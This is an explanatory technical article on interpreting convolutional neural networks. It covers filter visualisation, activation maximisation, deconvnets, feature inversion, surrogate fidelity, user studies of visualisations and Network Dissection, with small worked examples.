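# Methods for interpreting convolutional neural networks, from filter visualisation to surrogate trees and linear models

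## Convolutional networks and the kinds of explanation sought

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "street". Training adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the scores are mostly right on a large set of labelled pictures, so nobody writes the rules that lead from the pixels to the scores. The network can be very accurate, but nobody can tell how it reaches its scores by reading the weights. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) puts ResNet, a popular image classifier, at about 50 million learned weights and ten billion arithmetic operations per image.

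Some interpretation methods produce pictures of what one part of a CNN responds to, some mark the pixels that mattered for one answer, and some fit a much smaller model that gives nearly the same outputs. One practical reason to use them is that a CNN can reach high accuracy by relying on something irrelevant to the task. Spielman and Zwolak (2026), in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, raise this worry about CNNs that detect solitons, a kind of solitary wave, in images of ultracold gas. The network may have memorised camera artefacts or background structure, and a high score on test images from the same camera would not reveal this.

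CNNs were the standard tool for image recognition for years. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on every other, have since replaced them for some tasks. CNNs are still used in 2026, for instance on scientific images like those of Spielman and Zwolak. Interpretation methods that need only a model's outputs can be applied to transformers with little or no change, but methods that work with filters cannot be applied directly.

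### From pixels to class scores

The basic part of a CNN is the filter (other texts say kernel or channel), a small set of learned weights that the network slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products, usually with a learned constant called the bias. The sums, arranged by position, form a grid called the filter's feature map, and each value in the grid is an activation.

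Take a 4×4 image of a bright stripe on a dark ground, with 1 for bright and 0 for dark, and a 2×2 filter without a bias:

```
image          filter
0 1 1 0        -1  1
0 1 1 0        -1  1
0 1 1 0
0 0 0 0
```

In the top left corner, the filter covers the pixels 0, 1, 0, 1, and the sum is (−1)·0 + 1·1 + (−1)·0 + 1·1 = 2. One step to the right, it covers four bright pixels, and the sum is 0. After another step to the right, it covers 1, 0, 1, 0, and the sum is −2. Repeating this at the six lower positions completes the feature map, shown in the first grid below. The other two grids show the next two operations.

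```
feature map     after ReLU     after pooling
2  0 -2         2 0 0          2 0
2  0 -2         2 0 0          2 0
1  0 -1         1 0 0
```

This filter gives high values where dark turns to bright from left to right, so it detects the left edge of the stripe. The right edge gives negative values, which the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, sets to zero. A second filter with the signs reversed would detect the right edge. Max pooling, the variant of pooling used here, then shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 window, which loses some detail about the edge's exact position.

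The network ends with one or more dense layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input. Suppose the class "stripe on the left" has the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 for the four pooled values, read row by row, and a bias of −1. Its class score is then 2 − 0 + 2 − 0 − 1 = 3. A last step converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. Most interpretation methods use the unconverted score, which many papers call the logit.

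A real network stacks many such layers. A filter in a later layer slides over all the previous layer's feature maps at once, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and filters in still later layers can respond to combinations of those. Each activation also depends on a larger part of the image than activations in earlier layers do. Gilpin and colleagues describe ResNet as having about 100 layers, each computing between 64 and 2,048 channels. Using the same weights at every position keeps the number of weights manageable. A 5×5 filter on a greyscale image has 25 weights, while a neuron connected separately to every pixel of a 100×100 image needs 10,000.

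### Linear in pieces

The whole network is far from linear, but because it uses ReLU, it is linear near almost any given image. Several later methods depend on this. In the top right window of the example, the sum was −2. Brightening one of the dark pixels there from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum to −1.9, but ReLU still returns 0, so nothing after it changes. In the top left window, the same small change takes the activation from 2 to 1.9. Each ReLU is therefore linear except at the point where it switches between off, with a constant output of zero, and on, with an output equal to its input.

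*What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) gives a short derivation for a whole network. Write each layer's weights as a matrix W and its biases as a vector b, and write the on/off states of its ReLUs as a matrix S with ones and zeros on the diagonal. With three layers and input x, the output is

f(x) = W₃S₂(W₂S₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

The states S₁ and S₂ depend on x. But hold them fixed, and the expression multiplies out to

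f(x) = (W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁)x + a constant,

which is a plain linear formula with one weight per pixel. (Strictly it is affine, because of the constant; the literature mostly says linear.) A convolution is only a weighted sum, so it fits into a matrix W like any other layer. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) makes this point for convolutional and residual layers and for skip connections, the shortcuts by which ResNet carries a layer's input past it. Max pooling adds switches of its own, since it too is linear once it is settled which value in each window is largest.

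All inputs with the same pattern of on and off states form one activation region. Each switch contributes one linear inequality, so the region is a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Two neighbouring activation regions can have the same formula, so *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) distinguishes activation regions from linear regions, the larger pieces on which the function is linear. Small networks have few regions. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) finds three linear regions in the plane for a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The nine ReLUs of the stripe example allow at most 2⁹ = 512 patterns. AlexNet, an influential CNN from 2012, has about 650,000 neurons and far too many regions to list.

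For any single image, though, the formula of its region is easy to compute. *Locally Linear Attributes* notes that the region's weight matrix is the network's Jacobian, the table of gradients that give how fast each class score changes as each pixel changes. The gradients therefore describe the network exactly inside the region, but not necessarily outside it. Covering up a patch of the image will almost always flip some of the switches and so move the image into a different region, which means that gradient-based and masking-based explanations of the same image can disagree even when both are correct.

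### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

One response to these problems is to avoid using a CNN. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a book on interpretable machine learning, distinguishes interpretability by design, where the training procedure can only produce readable models such as short decision trees, from post hoc interpretability, where a method is applied to a model after training. Readable models are not always less accurate. On the soliton images, Spielman and Zwolak found that an explainable boosting machine, whose prediction is a sum of one learned curve per feature plus a few terms for pairs of features, did better than a CNN. They also regard the usual heat maps for CNNs as heuristic visualisations that fall well short of explaining transparently how each physical feature affects the decision.

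That is a good argument for trying the readable model first, but it depends on having suitable features. The boosting machine used a handful that physicists had been able to design because they knew what a soliton looks like. Nobody has a comparable list for telling a thousand kinds of everyday object apart in photographs, so the choice there is usually between a CNN (or a transformer) with a post hoc explanation and one without.

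There is some middle ground. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2021) distinguish post hoc methods, which they call passive, from active methods, which change the network's architecture or training to make it easier to explain. For example, an active method may add a training penalty that pushes the network towards behaving like a decision tree.

Model-specific post hoc methods need the network's weights, gradients or activations, whereas model-agnostic ones need only the outputs on inputs the user chooses. Model-agnostic methods therefore work equally well on a CNN, a transformer or a system behind a company's web interface.

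Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, but definitions of a global explanation vary. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls a model globally interpretable only if a person can follow its entire reasoning to every possible outcome. Molnar requires only that a global method describe average behaviour over a dataset. Hardly any explanation of a large CNN meets the first standard, and in practice "global" has the second meaning. Zhang and colleagues add a semi-local level for explanations that cover a group of similar inputs.

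None of these boundaries is sharp. Molnar's example is linear regression, the standard case of a readable model. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives the Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. Textbooks classify Shapley values as a post hoc, model-agnostic method.

### Two older maps of the field

Researchers were trying to extract readable rules from neural networks well before deep CNNs. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, sorted the attempts into classes that are still in use. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, restate them as follows:

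- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and build rules that explain its outputs in terms of its inputs.
- Decompositional methods extract separate rules for parts of the network, such as single neurons, so that the rules together account for the whole.
- Eclectic methods do some of both.

Pedagogical methods are now called model-agnostic and decompositional ones model-specific, but papers on trees and rules still use the older terms.

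Gilpin and colleagues proposed a broader classification, based on what is being explained. Explanations of processing address why a particular input leads to a particular output, much like tracing a program's execution. The survey lists four kinds: linear proxies, decision trees, rule extraction and salience maps (more commonly called heat maps). Explanations of representation describe what information the network contains, much like an account of a program's data structures. They can concern whole layers, single neurons or filters, or directions that combine many neurons. The third category covers networks designed to produce their own explanations, for instance as a sentence beginning with "because".

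Zhang and colleagues object that this scheme groups linear proxies with rule extraction as proxy methods, although a linear proxy is local and extracted rules are usually global. The objection is fair, because a linear model fitted to the network's behaviour around one photograph provides very little information about its behaviour on the next. Still, the grouping is useful for testing, because linear models, trees and rule sets all produce outputs that anyone can compare with the network's. A heat map makes no predictions, so it is harder to test.

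The table places the main families of methods on these scales.

| Family | What it needs | Usual scope | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that show what a filter responds to | Activations, often gradients | Global | Representation |
| Names for filters and directions | Activations | Global | Representation |
| Heat maps from gradients and activations | Gradients or activations | Local | Processing |
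| Linear models fitted to masked images | Outputs only | Local | Processing |
| Trees fitted to the network's outputs | Outputs only | Global | Processing |
| Trees built on the network's filters | Activations, sometimes special training | Mostly global | Both |
| Extracted rules | Either | Mostly global | Processing, sometimes both |

### Fidelity and accuracy

Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by whether a person can understand it and whether it is complete, meaning that it describes the system accurately enough to anticipate its behaviour. These criteria conflict, since a printout of every weight and operation would be complete but too detailed for a person to understand.

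For a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the network's outputs, the usual measure of completeness is fidelity: how closely its outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. If the outputs are classes, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree, the form that *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) writes out:

fidelity = (inputs for which surrogate and network give the same class) / (all inputs).

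If the outputs are scores, the common choice is R-squared. *When stakes are high* (2020) uses it to compare surrogates with a black-box model. With f for the network, g for the surrogate and f̄ for the network's mean score over the inputs,

R² = 1 − Σ(g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)².

R² is the share of the variation in the network's scores that the surrogate reproduces. Suppose the network gives four images the scores 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the surrogate gives them 5, 4, 2 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2, the squared distances from the mean of 3 add up to 20, and R² is 0.9. R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate that always predicts the mean, and negative for one that does worse than that. R² can differ from class fidelity. If a score above 3 means "dog", this surrogate assigns all four images to the same class as the network, so its class fidelity is 100%.

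Accuracy is agreement with the true labels, whereas fidelity is agreement with the network. Guidotti and colleagues measure fidelity by treating the black box's outputs as the correct answers. Suppose a network sorts 100 images into two classes and gets 80 right, and a surrogate agrees with it on 90. The surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on which model is right in each of the ten disagreements. At 90%, the surrogate is the better classifier, but all ten disagreements are mistakes by the network that the surrogate corrects, and so hides from someone checking the network.

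A model can reproduce another's predictions with high fidelity without sharing its decision structure. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Interpreting Random Forests*, which deals with large collections of decision trees.

### The three-region example

Comparing methods is easier on a function small enough to check by hand. Divide an image into three regions, A, B and C. Each is either present (1) or masked (0), where masking means replacing its pixels with a neutral fill value, the baseline. Write a, b and c for the three states. The class score is

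score = 4·min(1, a + b) + c.

One can picture a photograph of a dog with the face in A, the tail in B and some grass in C. Either the face or the tail is enough for the full 4 points, having both adds nothing, and the grass adds 1 point regardless. These are all eight cases:

| | Neither A nor B | A only | B only | Both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C masked | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C present | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

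The function is also a small ReLU network, because min(1, a + b) equals (a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1). This matters for methods that need gradients, which also require values between 0 and 1 to represent a region partly faded into the baseline. The score is 4a + 4b + c while a + b is below 1 and the ReLU is off, and 4 + c once a + b exceeds 1 and the ReLU is on. The image to be explained has all three regions present, so a + b = 2 and the score is 5.

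## Images that show what a filter responds to

The filters in the first layer of a CNN can be read directly. Each filter has one weight per pixel and colour, so drawing the weights as a small image shows the pattern it detects. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, note that first-layer filters often become stroke detectors after training on handwritten digits and edge detectors after training on patches of photographs. AlexNet has two groups of filters that stay separate for the first several layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, found that one group carries mainly coarse colour and the other mainly fine differences in brightness, although nothing in the network's design had encouraged this division.

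The weights of a first-layer filter show what it responds to because the filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Among all 2×2 patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one with the highest activation is proportional to the filter. For the stripe filter of the previous section, whose two rows are both −1, 1, this patch is dark on the left and bright on the right. In deeper layers, the weights apply to feature maps instead of pixels, so a drawing of them means very little to a person.

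The simplest way to study a deeper filter is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the few that activate the filter most. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that it is unclear how many of these images to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each image caused the activation. Cropping helps with the last problem. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows only the most activating patches, because early-layer features often respond to just a few patches of a photograph, sometimes only one, which makes the whole photograph uninformative. But a crop still contains everything that happens to occur together, so a filter for dogs' eyes and a filter for dogs' faces may well have the same top nine photographs.

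### Computing an image instead of finding one

Erhan and colleagues proposed a way around the dataset, which they named activation maximisation. The weights of the trained network stay fixed, and an optimiser changes the pixels to make the chosen activation as high as possible. In its general form, the problem is to find

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)],

where x is the image, a(x) is the activation, R(x) is a penalty on unwanted kinds of image and λ sets the penalty's strength. For a filter, a(x) is usually the average over its feature map. For a class, it is the class score. The procedure is gradient ascent:

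1. Start from random noise or a uniform image.
2. Run the image through the network and compute a(x).
3. Compute the gradient of a(x) − λR(x) with respect to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction of the gradient: x ← x + η(∇a(x) − λ∇R(x)), where η is the step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the value stops rising.

For a single 2×2 patch and the stripe filter w, with the sum of squared pixels as the penalty and λ and η both 0.5, the update is x ← x + 0.5(w − x). Starting from zero, the patch is 0.5w after one step, 0.75w after two and 0.875w after three, and it converges on w. The method therefore just returns the weights of a first-layer filter.

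Anything more complicated can have many maxima. In the three-region example, if all three regions start masked, the steps are small, there is no penalty, and a, b and c stay between 0 and 1, the face and the tail fade in at the same rate until a and b are both 0.5. The ReLU then switches on, the gradients for a and b drop to zero, and only the grass continues to fade in. The final image has the face and the tail at half strength and the grass at full strength, with a score of 5. The image doesn't show that the face alone would have been enough, and a different starting point would have given a different mixture.

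Erhan and colleagues worked with two types of network that learned without labels, on handwritten digits and on 12×12 patches of photographs. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average strength of the training images. To their surprise, nine random starts for the same unit mostly led to the same pattern. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a CNN trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised class scores, with the sum of squared pixels as the penalty. They avoided the class probability because an optimiser can raise it by lowering the other classes' scores, without making the image look any more like the chosen class.

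### Noise, and how to suppress it

Without a strong penalty, activation maximisation on a modern CNN produces mostly noise. In *Feature Visualization*, the article that made the technique popular, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe images full of fine, meaningless patterns that the network still responds to strongly. They consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Pooling and convolutions that skip positions seem to be part of the cause, since both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but nobody fully understood the rest.

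The squared-pixel penalty does little to prevent this. The rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 have the same sum of squares, 2, though the first alternates at every pixel and the second has a single edge. Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi used, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels instead. The sum of the squared differences is 3 for the alternating row and 1 for the other. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect, but both methods also weaken real edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such constraints, known as regularisers, and got clearer images than earlier work.

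Another approach, jitter, is to shift the image at random by a few pixels before each step, and often to rotate or rescale it slightly. Noise that depends on exact pixel positions tends to lose its effect when the image moves, while an eye or an ear still activates the filter. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

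Olah and colleagues also changed what the optimiser adjusts. In the Fourier parametrisation, it adjusts the strengths of the waves of different frequencies that add up to the image, rescaled so that every frequency has equal energy. A similar transformation removes the correlations between colours. These transformations change the path of the ascent, and therefore the local maximum it reaches, but not which image has the highest activation. The images improved a great deal, though Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

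The strongest constraint is a learned image prior. A second network, trained to generate realistic images, turns a short list of numbers into a picture, and the optimiser adjusts only those numbers. This method produces the most photorealistic visualisations, but it makes it hard to tell which features come from the network under study and which come from the generator. A dog's nose may appear because the filter responds to noses, or because the generator always includes a nose when it produces a dog.

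That trade-off is still the main problem in recent work. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed penalties may bring in outside biases, and that diffusion models guided by text prompts lose information when the method converts an image into a prompt. It proposes a diffusion-based method, EnergyDPS, intended to avoid both problems. *VITAL* (2025) pushes the image's internal features towards the distribution found in real photographs. Its images look much more natural than those from older methods, but it still gets complex spatial arrangements wrong, such as the parts of an ambulance.

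A single image can also leave out most of what a filter responds to. Olah and colleagues therefore optimised several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. In the three-region example, a term like this would favour face and grass in one image and tail and grass in another. In GoogLeNet (also known as Inception V1), the resulting images showed that one neuron responded to several kinds of ball and that another, polysemantic neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. Rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes.

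### Tracing an activation back and inverting a layer

The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, starts from a real photograph and one activation that the photograph caused. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to find the pattern in the photograph that was responsible:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record which position held the maximum in each pooling window. These records are the "switches".
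2. In the layer of interest, set every activation except the chosen one to zero.
3. Unpool: put the value back at the position that the switch recorded.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: apply the same filters in reverse, so that each value spreads over the area that the filter had covered, in proportion to the weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the pixels are reached.

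In the stripe example, choose the 2 at the bottom left of the pooled grid. Its switch points to the middle row of the feature map, first column. Unpooling puts the 2 there, rectifying leaves it alone, and filtering multiplies it by the filter's weights:

```
 0  0  0  0
-2  2  0  0
-2  2  0  0
 0  0  0  0
```

This is a piece of the stripe's left edge. The right edge is missing because it contributed nothing to this activation.

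The gradient of the same activation is this grid divided by 2. Simonyan and colleagues showed that any deconvnet computes the gradient, except at the ReLUs. At each ReLU, the deconvnet removes negative values from the signal it passes back, while the gradient removes values at positions where the ReLU was off in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation, a method for heat maps, removes both. A deconvnet also relies heavily on its switches. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which studies a network without max pooling, reports that the method gave no sharp, recognisable structure for that network's higher layers.

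Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to the nine strongest activations of each feature map they examined. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects such as keyboards. The visualisations for one layer-5 map showed that it responded to grass in the background of nine photographs that otherwise seemed to have nothing in common. Zeiler and Fergus also checked some of the visualisations by sliding a grey square over the photograph. The feature map's activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the visualisation.

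The method also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve a network's accuracy, a result reported in few visualisation papers. They used it to examine AlexNet and saw that the first-layer filters covered very coarse and very fine patterns with little in between, and that the second layer had artefacts from filters that moved four pixels at a time. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the step from four pixels to two, and the network classified ImageNet photographs more accurately.

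Feature inversion concerns a whole layer, not one filter. Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted to know how much of a photograph one can recover from the layer's activations alone. If Φ(x) stands for the activations that image x produces, and Φ₀ for those of the original photograph, the method searches for

x* = argmin [‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)].

The first term is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, and R is again a penalty that favours natural-looking images. The search starts from noise and needs no switches, so everything in the resulting image comes from the activations or the penalty.

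Photographs reconstructed from the convolutional layers of a close copy of AlexNet were all recognisable, though increasingly fuzzy with depth. Reconstructions from the dense layers showed parts of the original object in new arrangements. For example, a picture of a flamingo became several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different places and sizes. Even the final layer, which has only 1,000 numbers, preserved some visual elements.

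According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, deconvnets show how the network obtains an output, whereas inversion shows what information the output preserves. Unlike both, activation maximisation does not involve any particular photograph. In the three-region example, inverting the score of 5 could return the picture without the face or the picture without the tail, since both also score 5.

Inversion also gave early evidence that two images can produce similar activations without sharing anything a person would recognise. The average error for the last layer was 8.5% of the typical distance between two photographs' activations. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reduced the penalty, the error fell to about 5%, but the images hardly resembled photographs any more.

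### Whether the images help people predict a network

For years, researchers judged visualisations mostly by how convincing they looked. A better test is whether they help people predict the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's utility as people's accuracy in making such predictions with the explanation, minus their accuracy without it.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on filters inside a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map in GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or photographs from ImageNet. With ten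 participants, accuracy was 82% for synthetic images and 92% for photographs. Without reference images it was close to 50%, the level of guessing. Synthetic images therefore improved accuracy by a substantial margin, roughly 30 percentage points, but the photographs, intended only as a baseline, improved it more.

A second experiment with 23 participants found a larger gap, with 72% accuracy for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. When participants had only one strongly activating image as a reference, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. People who knew CNNs did no better than the others. Filters that Olah and colleagues had selected as especially interpretable gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones, but the difference was not significant.

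Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the question is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users want to understand how a network behaves on natural images, which seems right. But the task did not test whether synthetic images separate the cause of an activation from things that merely accompany it, which was the argument for using them.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether visualisations help people identify what causes a filter to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a filter and covered a square patch in each of two copies. One patch was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the filter more. If a visualisation isolates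 the cause of the activation, people who have seen it should be able to tell which patch matters more.

The experiment involved 323 crowd workers, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image. Accuracy was 60% with no references, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the important patch. A simple rule, such as always preferring the copy that hides less of the main object, reached 63% without any references. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. The supposed advantage of synthetic images did not appear in the one task designed to reveal it, although a square of fixed size may be too crude to isolate what a filter responds to.

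Larger and newer models do not seem easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine models, collecting more than 130,000 responses. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in every model tested with both. The researchers made no synthetic images for the vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted method for doing so. Synthetic images helped noticeably more with a model trained to resist adversarial examples than with its ordinary counterpart, as one would expect if adversarial noise is part of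 the problem.

More worryingly, synthetic images in the same study helped people recognise a filter's most extreme inputs but very little else. In the main experiment, people chose between two photographs from the extreme ends of the filter's range, and accuracy with natural references was about 80%. For two models, Zimmermann and colleagues made the choice slightly harder by taking the photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance (50%) with synthetic ones.

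Even the higher scores may exaggerate how much people understood. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a trial in which the weakly activating references show corn. A participant can reject the query photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments had said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. The 2026 paper proposes a control that replaces the strongly activating references with images that contain almost no information about the feature. Participants who still score above 50% must be using something other than an understanding of the feature.

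Most of these results concern the 2017 method. *VITAL* reports a user study in which its images were easier to interpret than those of earlier visualisation methods, which is a weaker result than being easier to interpret than photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used the covered-patch task with 174 participants to evaluate MACO, another newer method, and found that both the kind of visualisation and the network significantly affected accuracy. The units tested came from the output layer, though, where each already has a class name.

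### Whether the network processes them as it does photographs

A synthetic image may also activate a filter by a route that photographs never take. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on GoogLeNet with visualisations of its output classes. If the visualisation of "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured the rank correlation between two images' activations at each layer, then rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is that of two photographs from different classes.

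For the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between visualisations and photographs of the same class was close to 0. In the middle of the network, a cat visualisation was no more like a photograph of a cat than like one of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have different edges and textures from a photograph. But according to Olah and colleagues, the middle layers detect parts of objects, so the differences there are a serious problem.

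The problem with optimised images is more likely to come from maximising the activation than from the images being artificial. *CoSy* (2024) compared generated images of 50 classes with photographs and found that the output neurons responded similarly to both. That check covers only the final layer, where even the optimised images of Geirhos and colleagues had become more similar to photographs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model that predicts brain responses. Its optimised image activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. Activation beyond what any photograph produces may not be a good guide to how a model responds to photographs.

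A user who knows a function's highest and lowest values can guess the midpoint for every new image and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images that produce those values can guarantee a smaller error. It cannot even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

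In the three-region example, the score is highest, 5, when all regions are present and lowest, 0, when all are masked. A second network with score 5c, which depends only on the grass, also reaches its maximum of 5 and minimum of 0 on these two images. For a photograph of a dog without grass, however, the first network gives 4 and the second gives 0. Someone who had only the two extreme images could not tell the networks apart.

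The negative results extend to linear functions of two or more pixels, even though activation maximisation recovered the stripe filter exactly. The difference comes from which images are allowed. Geirhos and colleagues let every pixel range from 0 to 1, so the best image sets each pixel with a positive weight to 1, whether the weight is large or small. Erhan and colleagues instead fixed the overall strength of the image, which makes the best image proportional to the weights. Fixing the strength does not solve the problem for deep networks in general. The theorem rules out certainty about an arbitrary network, but a visualisation can still be informative about a particular one.

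Anyone who can modify a network can change its visualisations in almost any way they like while barely affecting its behaviour on photographs, so an outside auditor should not rely on these images.

### Visualisations as hypotheses

Olah and colleagues wrote that visualisation by itself would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. They used it more as a way to form a guess, which they then checked. One image for a unit in GoogLeNet had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. A more diverse set of images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur was a better guess. The photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, though they also included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur.

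Geirhos and colleagues, the sharpest critics, give nearly the same advice. They consider visualisations useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and recommend always combining them with other methods, including looking at photographs from the dataset. Given the results of the experiments with people, it makes sense to look at the photographs first.

Synthetic images are more useful where a dataset has few relevant examples. Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and got a black-and-white mosaic, which may be rare among photographs. *SALVE* (2025) trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activations to extract features from many units together, then applies activation maximisation to those features. It still uses the older remedies of penalising squared pixel values and total variation, and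 randomly transforming the image at every step.

Neuroscientists have gone further in treating the images as predictions. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) computes images from a network-based model of the human visual system and uses them to alter brain activity measured by fMRI. Earlier work did something similar with recordings from macaque visual cortex. If the model is wrong about a brain area, the measurement can reveal it. The corresponding check is much easier with a CNN. Anyone who suspects that a filter responds to fur can run the network on photographs with and without fur and compare the filter's activations.

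## Naming what filters and directions represent

A person can guess from a visualisation what a filter responds to, but a large CNN has thousands of filters, and two people may describe the same image differently. Several methods therefore assign names automatically. A name is also easier to test than an image, because anyone can check whether it holds on new photographs.

### Matching filters to labelled pixels

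Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each filter as if its job were to mark the pixels that belong to some concept, and measured how well it did that job. This requires images in which people have already outlined and named things. Bau and colleagues merged several collections of such images into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. The procedure for one filter is:

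1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the filter's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of all these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) across the whole dataset: the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, divided by the number that are marked, labelled or both.
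5. Name the filter after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose the dataset has 100,000 pixels. The filter marks 500 of them, people have labelled 2,000 as "dog", and 300 are in both groups. The IoU is 300 / (500 + 2,000 − 300) = 0.136, so the filter is labelled a dog detector unless another concept scores higher. Real scores are similar in size, and the project page of Bau and colleagues lists 0.216 for a dog filter in a ResNet, 0.142 for a house filter and 0.293 for a train filter.

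A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, though less so than it looks, because 500 marked pixels can't cover 2,000 dog pixels and the highest possible IoU in this example is therefore 0.25. An overlap of 97 pixels would be enough, so a filter could be named "dog" with four fifths of its marked pixels on something else.

People agreed with many of the automatic names, but far from all. The test used an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and raters saw 15 images per filter with the most activating regions highlighted. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 filters had a description people could agree on. For these filters, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by people. About 138 filters, or 54% of the layer, therefore had an acceptable automatic name. In the first layer, people could interpret 57 of 96 filters, and raters accepted only 37% of the automatic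 names for those. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, breaks the results down by type of concept. Even in the last layer, raters accepted only 39% of the names for texture filters, compared with 75% for object filters.

A later version replaces the human labels with a segmentation model, a network that outlines and names objects automatically. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used it in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* to examine the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another CNN. The filters matched 93 concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The network had been trained only on the names of scenes, such as "airfield" or "kitchen", without labels for objects such as airplanes or ovens.

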